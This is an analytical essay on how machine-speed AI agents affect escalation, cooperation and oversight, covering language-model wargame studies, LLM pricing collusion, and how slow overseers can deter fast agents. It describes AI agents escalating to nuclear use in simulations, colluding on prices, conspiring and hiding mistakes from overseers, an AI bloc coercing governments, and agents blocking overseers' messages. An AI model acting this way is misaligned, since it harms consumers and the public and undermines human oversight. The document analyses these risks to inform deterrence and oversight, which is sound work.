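In October 2026 the prospect of fast attacks was enough to make defenders act. With the help of AI models, researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported the release of fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many feared that attackers with AI would move before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and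 others temporarily limited access to their sites.

*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The fears of mass attacks may have been exaggerated, or the precautions may have worked.

Like the states in Schelling's argument, the website owners acted because they expected an attack. But limiting access to one's own site threatens nobody, so a rival has nothing to respond to. In the escalation loop, a defensive agent that only closes off its own network has a g of zero. False alarms can still do serious harm, but the defender bears it.

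### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which copies of one language model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies sent messages and chose up to three other actions from a list that ran from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points (peace, a recent invasion and a recent cyber attack).

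Every model escalated at first, and the countries they controlled built up their armed forces from all three starting points. In some runs, escalation rose by more than 50 per cent in a single turn, and these jumps followed no reliable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

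These models are long out of date, and their behaviour was easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model that had little safety training. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. The simulated countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less. A military that wanted aggressive agents could presumably write the opposite instruction just as easily.

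It is harder to establish how people would behave in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario.

Payne used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and found much more escalation. The models played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a full-scale nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war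 occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the simulation randomly made GPT-5.2's chosen action more severe.

These random accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of games, imitated technical failures and unauthorised acts. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. The models sometimes used the misunderstanding to look dangerously unpredictable instead of trying to clear it up. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats or attacks. No model chose any of the eight forms of concession, even when losing. If real cyber agents behaved this way, their g would often be above 1.

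League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, dispute that such results reveal a tendency in the models to escalate. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute repeatedly avoided war, even after one received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were soon used. This suggests that the goal mattered more than the model. But they played only a few runs of each version, and they let the models write their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a list. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

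The largest study found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could do nothing, or they could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

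This is easier to reconcile with Payne's results than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

of games. Repetition alone could therefore account for about half of Payne's 95 per cent. The rest may come from harsher scenarios, different options or the way each move provoked the next.

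Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. With this much variation, a state would find it very hard to predict how a rival's model would interpret its signals.

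None of these experiments varied how quickly the players could respond, so they are evidence about g, not about speed. The closest was Payne's use of deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the deadlines set when the game ended, after which a losing side had nothing more to lose, and did not give the model less time to think. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

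### Why cyber conflict has seldom escalated

States have attacked each other's computers for more than two decades, and no publicly known cyber attack has started a war. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan give several reasons in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A state that wants to retaliate with a cyber attack may not have one ready, because access to a particular target can take months or years to prepare. Its tools may fail or do little damage, and using them may reveal methods it would rather keep secret. Cyber attacks also rarely do enough harm to make military retaliation seem worthwhile.

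In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did similar damage by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks.

A cyber operation can also take the place of a military strike. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and the United States attacked Iranian military computers instead. By contrast, Israel responded to hacking with force in May 2019, bombing a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

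This evidence is stronger than the simulations because it concerns real states with something to lose. It suggests that g has usually been below 1 when people made the decisions. If automated systems showed the same restraint, their exchanges would also fade, but faster.

This restraint comes partly from slow preparation, which is the part AI is most likely to remove. Claude did most of the work in the campaign Anthropic described, and AI models helped researchers find the flaws in PHP. A state that once needed months to prepare a suitable reply might soon need only hours. Limits on damage should last longer, since they depend on what the target controls and how well its owner can repair it. But agents could attack many targets at once, so total damage could still grow.

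Kreps and Schneider found this reluctance in people, and an automated system has it only if its designers build it in. Trump could choose a cyber attack over air strikes because both were available. An agent that controls only cyber tools cannot make that substitution, but it also cannot launch an air strike, which limits escalation. Fast cyber exchanges can lead to war only if someone connects the agents to weapons or people decide to use force.

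The historical record is also too short to rule out a small risk per incident. Suppose it contains 400 independent incidents and no wars. By a statistical rule of thumb, the risk of war could be as high as 3/400, or 0.75 per cent, per incident. At 20 incidents a year, that would mean one war about every seven years. If automated systems produced 400 comparable incidents a month, the same risk would mean three wars a month. The true risk is surely much lower, and most automated clashes would be trivial, but 20 years without a war cannot show that far more incidents would be safe.

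Humans should still have time to deliberate before nuclear weapons, at least, are used. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of that decision. But a fast cyber exchange could shorten the time available. Leaders might have to decide whether to use force minutes after dozens of automated attacks and replies, before their analysts knew which side had started the exchange. They might also be relying on a model that would give different advice if asked again.

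## How fast reactions help agents cooperate

Quick retaliation can also keep the peace, because a rival that expects an answer within seconds has little time to profit from an attack. Suppose that two companies, each able to use AI agents to spy on the other's network, face a prisoner's dilemma. Its four payoffs are known as T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (the sucker's payoff). In thousands of dollars a day, one company earns:

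| | The other holds back | The other spies |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| It spies | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each company earns more by spying, whatever the other does, so if neither could ever respond, both would spy and each would earn 1 instead of 3. They can avoid this if they keep dealing with each other and each threatens to spy permanently once the other spies.

### How short the reaction lag must be

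Let D be the reaction lag, here the time a company takes to discover the spying and answer it. Let r be the rate at which future earnings lose value, which combines impatience with the chance that the relationship ends. Earnings t days away then count for e^(−rt) of their amount, and holding back forever is worth R/r. A company that spies earns T until the other reacts and P from then on, which is worth

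[T × (1 − e^(−rD)) + P × e^(−rD)] / r.

Holding back is at least as good if

e^(−rD) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or one half. If r is 1 per day, as it is when the companies are perfectly patient and their relationship lasts a day on average, D must be below 0.69 days, or about 16.6 hours.

Agents that catch and answer spying within 30 seconds easily meet this condition, and T could rise from 5 to about 5,760 before betrayal became worthwhile. If the companies instead relied on managers who take 25 hours to respond, like the one at the bicycle firm, the threat of retaliation would be too weak to deter spying. Slow institutions can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for long enough. With the same payoffs and an r of 10 per cent a year, they could take almost seven years to respond. Two agents that meet for only ten minutes on average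 need to react within seven minutes.

The formula assumes that the gain from betrayal builds up gradually. If a spy can copy one valuable design in the first second, fast retaliation no longer limits the gain. Retaliation can cost the spy at most (R − P)/r, or $2,000 in this example, so stealing a design worth more than that is profitable however fast the victim reacts. The formula also uses the same lag for both players, although an overseer is usually much slower than the agents.

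### Sixty-second games

Many relationships have a known end, which should make cooperation impossible. Neither player can punish a betrayal in the last exchange, so both will betray each other there. They then have nothing to lose by betraying each other in the exchange before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange.

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) found that people who can react quickly do not behave this way. Pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted exactly 60 seconds, with a new partner each time. In the continuous version, they could switch between cooperation and betrayal at any time and saw the other's choice almost immediately. The median pair cooperated 89 per cent of the time. The median fell to 25 per cent when the 60 seconds were split into eight periods and players learned the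 other's choice only at the end of each, and to zero when they chose only once.

The payoffs affected cooperation much less in continuous play. Across four sets of payoffs, the median cooperation rate ranged from 81 to 93 per cent in the continuous version and from zero to 75 per cent with eight periods. In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of periods from two to 60. Cooperation never became established with two or four periods, approached the continuous level with 60, and fell almost linearly as the forced reaction lag grew.

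Their explanation is that players who react fast lose little by trusting someone for too long. In one version, each player earned 10 points if both cooperated for the whole game, 4 if both betrayed throughout, and 18 for betraying a cooperator throughout. The median student answered a betrayal in 0.62 seconds, about 1 per cent of the game. At that speed, a student who planned to cooperate until the end could do at most 0.12 points worse than one who knew exactly when the partner would betray them. Betraying 30 seconds before the partner planned to lost a student nearly 3 points. With eight periods, a student could lose 1.5 points by trusting too long and 2.25 by betraying that early, so the choice between them was much closer.

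When a student broke off cooperation with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually resumed it in 85 per cent of cases. These players therefore did not need a threat as harsh as permanent retaliation.

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, had already given a theoretical reason to expect cooperation. They treat continuous time as a series of moments that are ever closer together. Players then can't reason backward from a last exchange, because any betrayal before the end can still be punished at a later moment. If players can switch only a limited number of times and discard inferior strategies, they cooperate throughout in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Other theorists, using different assumptions, concluded that almost anything could happen, including constant betrayal.

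People take time to react, so they can only approximate this theory's conditions. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* describes an experiment that removed this delay from a simple timing game. Players behaved very differently in continuous time than in separate rounds, as the theory predicts. Software that reacts in milliseconds should come closer to the theory's conditions than the students in Santa Cruz did, though it may not reason as the theory assumes.

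In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) tested whether a known ending reduces cooperation when players can react quickly. They had 192 students in Bologna play games of either fixed or random length. In games of about 60 seconds, median cooperation was 84 per cent with a fixed ending and 85 per cent with a random one. In games of about 20 seconds, it was 79 per cent with a fixed ending but only 47 per cent with a random one. Players in the fixed-length games usually betrayed each other near the end, but they waited longer to do so as they gained experience. In the 60-second games, the average final betrayal came 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it in the last seven. A deadline may therefore do little to stop fast AI agents from cooperating on a task.

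Meeting the formula's condition makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on it. The researchers calculated that players who needed a second to react could sustain cooperation in games of random length that averaged two seconds. The games in the experiment averaged 20 seconds, yet the median player cooperated only 47 per cent of the time.

### When quick reactions destroy cooperation

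These players could all see exactly what the other did. When players see only noisy evidence of each other's actions, faster play can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that the simple formula treats alike: making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting information to them sooner. The three are equivalent only when players observe each other perfectly.

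Suppose two firms secretly agree to limit production and can monitor each other only through the market price. The day's average price is normally $6 if both comply and $5 if one overproduces, with random variation around each figure (a standard deviation of 25 cents). The firms set production once a day and start a price war if the average falls below $5.50. They will start a war by mistake on 2.3 per cent of the days when both comply, and detect overproduction on 97.7 per cent of the days when it occurs.

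If the firms instead change production every hour, they have to rely on hourly average prices, which are about five times as noisy as daily averages. To keep mistaken price wars as rare as before, they have to ignore any hourly price above $2.20, and they then catch an hour of cheating only 1.1 per cent of the time. An hour of cheating earns one twenty-fourth as much as a day, but it adds 94 times less risk of a price war, so cheating is about four times safer for the same gain.

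Judging only the daily average and ignoring the hourly prices doesn't solve the problem, because the firms can still respond during the day. If the price is high all morning, both firms know that the day will almost certainly pass the test, so both can cheat in the afternoon. If the morning price is low, each hopes that the other will cut production to raise the average. The same test works well when the firms have to wait before responding.

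In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that collusion is impossible in markets like this if firms can react quickly enough and the noisy information arrives continuously, even if the firms can pay each other. Collusion works best at an intermediate speed, when the time between reactions is long enough to reveal cheating but too short for a cheater to earn much. Their real-world example is a cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried to enforce a target price, which failed because a low price didn't reveal who had cheated. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. Fast AI agents could do something similar if they can bind themselves to wait and share better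 information.

Whether fast players can cooperate also depends on the kind of noise in the signals they receive. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that Pearce and colleagues studied signals that arrive as sudden, separate events. Players who move quickly can still sustain some cooperation if the event suggests that somebody has cheated, as an intrusion alarm does. They cannot if the event suggests that everyone is behaving well, because its absence during a short interval is almost no evidence of cheating.

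A laboratory test found only a weak version of the effect. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, paired students as producers who saw a noisy price but not each other's output. The students could change their output every one, two or three periods, and in theory they could sustain collusion only at the two-period interval. On average, they cooperated 25 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the intervals. When pairs could chat for two minutes before each game, cooperation rose to about 70 per cent at all three intervals. However, unbroken cooperation from the start lasted longest at the two-period interval, at 5.9 periods compared with about three at the others.

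Talking therefore affected cooperation far more than timing did. At the fastest speed, pairs who discussed being lenient after a single bad price also cooperated for longer. Language-model agents can easily have such conversations, so noise may hinder their cooperation less than the theory suggests.

### Peace and collusion look the same

The numbers in the spying example could also describe two shops. If both charge a high price, each earns 3. A shop that undercuts the other earns 5 until the other follows, and then both earn 1. Faster reactions protect the high price just as they protected the truce between the two companies. The high price hurts customers, but the payoffs don't include their losses. If the agents were hiding their mistakes for each other instead of raising prices, the payoffs wouldn't include the overseer's losses either.

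In the early 1990s, US airlines got a computerised system that let them change fares quickly and monitor their rivals' fares. Friedman and Oprea recount that, according to the US Justice Department, this made it easier to keep prices high, costing passengers up to $2 billion.

Speed may help cooperation most where agents can observe each other well. Shops post their prices publicly, and agents from one developer may share files and messages, so both can catch a defector almost at once. Hostile states hide their cyber operations, and a state may not know who attacked it. Speed could therefore help collusion more than it helps peace between states. Still, a reliable intrusion alarm is the kind of signal that can sustain some cooperation even in fast play.

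### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing is the best-studied case because researchers can calculate the competitive price and measure how far above it pricing programs end up. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how automatic repricing makes competition run at machine speed, so that monitoring and retaliation feed into each other. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) recounts that economists began to worry about collusion between such programs around 2015, and that the debate intensified with a 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn. In repeated price competition, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages.

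*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) showed that pricing agents built on language models do this too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues report that such agents may reach high prices faster than older learning programs, and that varying the wording of their instructions did not eliminate the effect. They then tested how well this collusion survives when the agents differ. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told each agent to maximise its profit over either the long or the short term. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but were not told how demand worked.

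| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rival prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The effects of patience and data fit the theory. A short-sighted agent has a high r, so future retaliation hardly deters it, and an agent with little data cannot tell when a rival has undercut it. The 36 per cent for three sellers is harder to explain, although three agents took longer than two to settle on a price. Using different sizes of model did not help buyers. A larger and a smaller model still charged 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the smaller one following the larger one's price.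 In real markets, too, the effect may depend on who else is using pricing software. Keppo and colleagues note that margins at the German petrol stations rose only where every local competitor had adopted it.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of speed. Its sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every sale, so each has a strong incentive to undercut the other. Agents that set a new price every period, with a full record of their rival's prices, kept prices high, while those that chose a pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods, from a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other.

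The reaction-lag condition predicts this, because a seller that undercuts a slow rival can keep all the sales for up to 25 or 50 periods. But the slower agents also had less detailed information, and they chose probabilities for a range of prices instead of a single price, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from speed.

In some pairings, prices could also stay above cost even though the two sellers kept undercutting each other. One agent set a high price, and the other learned to stay just below it. The first then occasionally cut its price to win some sales before raising it again.

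Older learning programs mostly competed in this market. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in all 28 combinations, and 25 pairs ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Q-learning was not among the seven, and Calvano's result came from a market where the sellers' goods differed, which makes undercutting less rewarding. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to settle, or about a week at one price per second. Language-model agents earned more against such programs by exploiting them while the programs were still learning.

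The same model could end up with high or competitive prices depending on how its owner set it up, so Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities cannot judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone. The authorities would also have to check how often the agent changes its price and what information it has about its rivals.

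## What a slow overseer can still deter

In most of the games described so far, both players could react equally fast. In online retail, some sellers react much more slowly than others. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two changed prices at any hour of the week, one changed them once a day before dawn, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning.

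For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more. Part of this difference may have causes other than pricing speed, such as customers who care less about price, although Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs explained little of it. They also found that after a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for that product more often than usual over the next two or three days. A firm that can change its prices every hour may therefore still take days to respond to a rival, perhaps because it needs time to collect and process the rival's prices.

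### Why a slow shop avoids a price war

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost nothing to supply. Each shop's sales are 1, minus its own price, plus the other shop's price. If they set their prices at the same moment and cannot respond to each other, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose one shop can respond instantly, while the other has to keep its price for a week. The fast shop's best response is always halfway between the slow shop's price and 1. The slow shop knows this and does best by charging 1.50, and the fast shop responds with 1.25. The slow shop earns 1.13 and the fast shop earns 1.56.

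The slow shop keeps its price high because the fast shop would respond immediately to a cut. If the fast shop's price were stuck at 1.25, the slow shop could earn 1.27 by cutting its own to about 1.13. But the fast shop would drop to 1.06, and the slow shop would earn only 1.05, less than before the cut. The shops have no agreement, and neither is punishing the other for past behaviour.

The slow shop also has little reason to speed up. If it became as fast as its rival, both shops would go back to charging 1 and earning 1. Brown and MacKay calculate that when the faster shop can respond halfway through the week, the slower one earns 1.08, so it would give up as much as 8 per cent of its profits to stay slower. Their model of the five real retailers suggests that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent.

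### How a fast firm can dictate prices

The fast shop in this example always does whatever pays best at the moment. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, consider a firm that can also commit itself, by programming its responses in advance and rarely changing the program. They assume that its rival cares only about profit in the current period, which rules out ordinary collusion. With a slightly different formula for sales, they get these prices:

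| Advantage of the firm with the algorithm | Its price | Its rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| *Collusion, for comparison* | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With both advantages, the firm charges 1.93 as long as its rival charges 2.15, and its algorithm instantly undercuts any other price. The rival could earn 1.29 by cutting its price to 1.31 if the algorithm did not respond, but the response would leave it with 0.75. It therefore stays at 2.15 and earns 0.76, hardly more than the 0.75 it would earn under normal competition. The firm with the algorithm earns 1.21, more than the 1.00 it would earn from collusion, and customers are worse off than they would be under a cartel.

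Commitment matters because the fast firm is tempted to undercut too. Once its rival charges 2.15, the fast firm's most profitable price at that moment is 1.38. Without a commitment, the fast firm would charge 1.38, and the rival, expecting this, would not charge 2.15.

The threat can work even if the rival does not know about it. Brown and MacKay also model a rival that ignores its competitor and adjusts its price in whichever direction raises its profit. Against a simpler algorithm that responds halfway through each period, this rival ends up charging 1.33. The algorithm lowers its own price whenever the rival does, so the rival learns that price cuts do not raise its profit.

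### A fast AI bloc and its slower rivals

A bloc of AI systems could use the same method against governments or companies that might otherwise resist it. Suppose a government that reviews its policy once a week is considering a ban on selling power equipment to a fast AI bloc. In arbitrary units, the government gains 10 a day from the ban until the bloc responds. The bloc then withdraws software that the country's hospitals depend on, and the government loses 3 a day until its next review.

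If the bloc takes five days to respond, the government gains 50 from the ban and then loses 6, for a net gain of 44. If the bloc responds within an hour, the government loses about 20. The ban benefits the government only if the response takes longer than about 1.6 days. Other governments may make the same calculation, and each may decide to leave the bloc alone. The bloc's rivals would then fail to check it even though they noticed what it was doing, had reason to resist and never agreed to cooperate with it.

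The result depends heavily on the government looking only one week ahead. A government that expects the bloc to become unstoppable within a year might accept a loss of 20 now to prevent a much larger one later. Brown and MacKay found that coercion can persist when the slower firm cares about the future, but it is no longer the only possible outcome. Having more rivals also helps, as prices fell from about twice the competitive level with one slower firm to 18 per cent above it with ten. Judging by the price model, the bloc would also gain far less if it were fast but could not commit itself. But software makes commitment easy, and governments would find it hard to tell whether anyone in the bloc could still call off its response.

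### How late a penalty can come

An overseer does not have to outpace the agents to deter them, as long as the eventual penalty outweighs what they gain in the meantime. Let g be the agents' gain per day from misbehaving, d the number of days before the overseer discovers it, p the chance that the overseer then manages to punish them, and L the loss they suffer if so. Ignoring any preference for earlier gains, restraint pays if

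g × d < p × L, or equivalently d < p × L / g.

Suppose a delivery company's agents overcharge customers by $2,000 a day and an auditor discovers it after 90 days, when the company has gained $180,000. If the auditor has a 30 per cent chance of proving the case and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $300,000, so the company is better off if its agents charge correctly. An audit at any time before day 150 would still deter the overcharging. If the agents complete one exchange a second, the speed gap is nearly eight million, but this does not matter by itself, because deterrence depends on how much the agents gain per day and not on how many messages they send.

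Speed does matter if it lets the agents do more harm per day. If they overcharge ten times as many customers, they gain $20,000 a day, and an audit deters them only if it comes within 15 days. For a 90-day audit to deter them, the authorities would have to raise the fine above $6 million.

A fine cannot deter offenders who know they will be out of reach before an inspector arrives. For example, a fraudster's agents might drain customers' accounts at $10,000 an hour for six hours, after which the fraudster and the money are beyond the reach of any court. If an inspector is sure to arrive after five hours and impose a $10 million fine, the fraudster gains $50,000 but loses $10 million. If the inspector is sure to arrive after seven hours, the fraudster gains $60,000 and pays no fine, so raising the fine to $1 billion would make no difference.

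Unpredictable inspections can restore some of the deterrent. Even a 1 per cent chance of an inspection within the six hours makes the expected fine $100,000, which is more than the fraud can bring in. A slow overseer with only a few inspectors should therefore keep the timing of inspections secret, unlike the manager who reads the purchasing report every morning at nine.

The people and companies in these examples care about money and will probably still exist when the fine arrives, but an AI agent may not. If half of a company's agents are retired every 30 days, only an eighth will remain after 90 days. A penalty that falls on the agents then has an eighth of its original effect, so the $300,000 in the first example is equivalent to $37,500, which is too little to deter them. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's task may ignore the penalty altogether.

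### Threats that can wait

Slow institutions can do much of their work in advance. A legislature that needs six months to pass a law can pass it before anyone deploys the agents. If repeal would also take six months, the law is a stronger deterrent, because the agents' owners have good reason to believe it will still apply if they break it. For example, a law could require a developer to deposit money that it automatically loses if an auditor proves a violation. This works even if the agent responsible no longer exists, because the deposit gives the developer a reason to control its agents. The deposit does little against a developer that expects to gain more than it would lose, or against agents that have escaped their developer's control.

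Late punishment also requires a reliable record of who did what and when. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (2011), Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers study players who observe each other's actions after a delay that may vary and that the other players cannot see. They assume that each observation is timestamped. Without a timestamp, a player who learned that a partner had cheated would not know which action to punish.

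One solution is for everyone to wait to respond to a choice until all of them have had time to learn of it. If two companies each make a choice every day, and each choice comes to light within six days, they can treat the days of the week as seven separate games. On Mondays they respond only to what happened on previous Mondays, on Tuesdays only to previous Tuesdays, and so on. Both companies have then seen a choice before either responds to it, so neither mistakes a justified punishment for an unprovoked attack.

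Players have to be more patient to cooperate when they see each other's choices after a delay. With the payoffs from the spying example, companies that see each other's choices immediately can cooperate if they value tomorrow's earnings at least half as much as today's. With the seven separate games, they have to value next week's earnings at least half as much as today's, which means valuing tomorrow's at least about 91 per cent as much as today's.

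Fudenberg and colleagues extend the idea to delays with no upper limit and to news that sometimes never arrives, but only under further assumptions, such as near-perfect observation between two players or regular communication. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) shows that cooperation is also possible when the delay is fixed but differs between pairs of players, as it would between fast agents and slow overseers. These results prove that patient players can cooperate, but not that they will. Patient agents could also use the same strategies to sustain a conspiracy.

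An agent that exists for a single day has no stake in what happens next week, so this kind of punishment cannot deter it. A durable record can still help, because the overseer can use it to trace the behaviour to the underlying model and withdraw or retrain every copy. The threat of this could deter an agent that cares about what later copies will do. For other agents, withdrawal or retraining prevents a repetition but does not deter the original act. In either case, the agents must not be able to edit the record.

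Conspirators can also be made to distrust each other. Competition authorities in many countries let the first member of a cartel to confess escape punishment. Suppose that two agents each expect to gain another 300 from a conspiracy, but will lose 1,000 if the other confesses first. Each can get zero by confessing now. If q is the chance that the other will confess, staying silent is worth

300 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q.

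This is negative once q exceeds 23 per cent, so even moderate distrust makes confession the better choice. The authority can investigate slowly as long as it knows which confession came first, and a timestamped inbox is enough for that.

Leniency could work well against agents that will run for months and come from competing companies. It offers nothing to an agent that will soon be shut down, unless the agent values some other reward, such as credit for completing its task. Copies of one model may all reason alike, so the offer may break up every conspiracy among them or none. Agents might also falsely report conspiracies to collect the reward or get a rival shut down, so the authority should require evidence that it can check against its own records.

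An overseer who controls physical assets can influence even an agent that does not mind being punished, as long as the agent wants its plan to succeed. Almost any long-term plan needs chips and electricity, and a committee that meets once a month can still refuse to approve the next shipment of chips or a connection to the grid. Even if the threat of refusal does not deter the agents, carrying it out limits what they can do next.

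But this leverage does not work against plans that run on computers the agents already have. It also disappears once the public depends so heavily on a data centre that no government would cut its power, as in Critch's story of the automated companies.

### When several overseers have to act together

If agents run in several countries, one government may be unable to stop them on its own. The governments then face a second delay, between when one of them understands the danger and when all of them are ready to act. This delay adds to d in the deterrence model. In the delivery company's case, a 90-day audit would deter, but if two regulators needed another 70 days to agree on a joint penalty, the total of 160 days would be too long.

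Slow meetings are only part of the difficulty. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle in computer science. Two generals on opposite hills will defeat the enemy in the valley if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy might capture.

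General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know this, so B sends a confirmation. B will not attack without knowing that A received the confirmation, so A has to confirm that too, and so on.

No number of messages is enough, even if every one gets through. Suppose that some plan works with a certain number of messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack whether or not that message arrives, so the plan would work without it. The same reasoning removes each earlier message in turn, but a general who has received no message does not know about the attack.

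The generals lack common knowledge. Common knowledge requires both to know about the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level.

Real organisations do not need certainty, and Halpern and Moses point out that the generals can coordinate with high probability if messages usually arrive. Coordination is harder if an opponent can choose which messages to block, as agents that had broken into the overseers' communications might. For this case, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that no method using R rounds of messages can guarantee a chance of disagreement below 1/R.

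A method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch achieves this. One party secretly draws a random number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each party counts how many levels of knowledge it has reached and acts only if its count is at least as high as the number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the parties disagree only if the counts differ and the number equals the higher one. The opponent cannot read the number, so it cannot cause a disagreement on purpose.

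Getting the risk of disagreement down to 1 per cent takes 100 rounds. Governments that exchange one round of messages a day would need more than three months. Agents planning something together face the same mathematical limit, but at one round a second they would need less than two minutes.

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed that when only one of two players learns which situation they are in, a small chance of lost messages can prevent them from cooperating, even if neither demands certainty. Suppose that two regulators each gain 1 if they halt a dangerous group of agents together, but a regulator that acts alone loses 2. Such danger is rare, and only the first regulator can see it. When it does, its computer alerts the second regulator's computer, and the two automatically confirm each other's messages until one is lost. Each message has a 1 per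 cent chance of being lost.

If the first regulator gets no confirmation, either its alert or the confirmation was lost. The alert is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can be lost only if the alert arrived. If the alert was lost, the second regulator will do nothing. The first regulator would therefore have a more than even chance of losing 2 by acting and a less than even chance of gaining 1, so it waits. A second regulator that received the alert, but no reply to its confirmation, reasons the same way and waits too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so neither regulator acts even after 50 confirmations.

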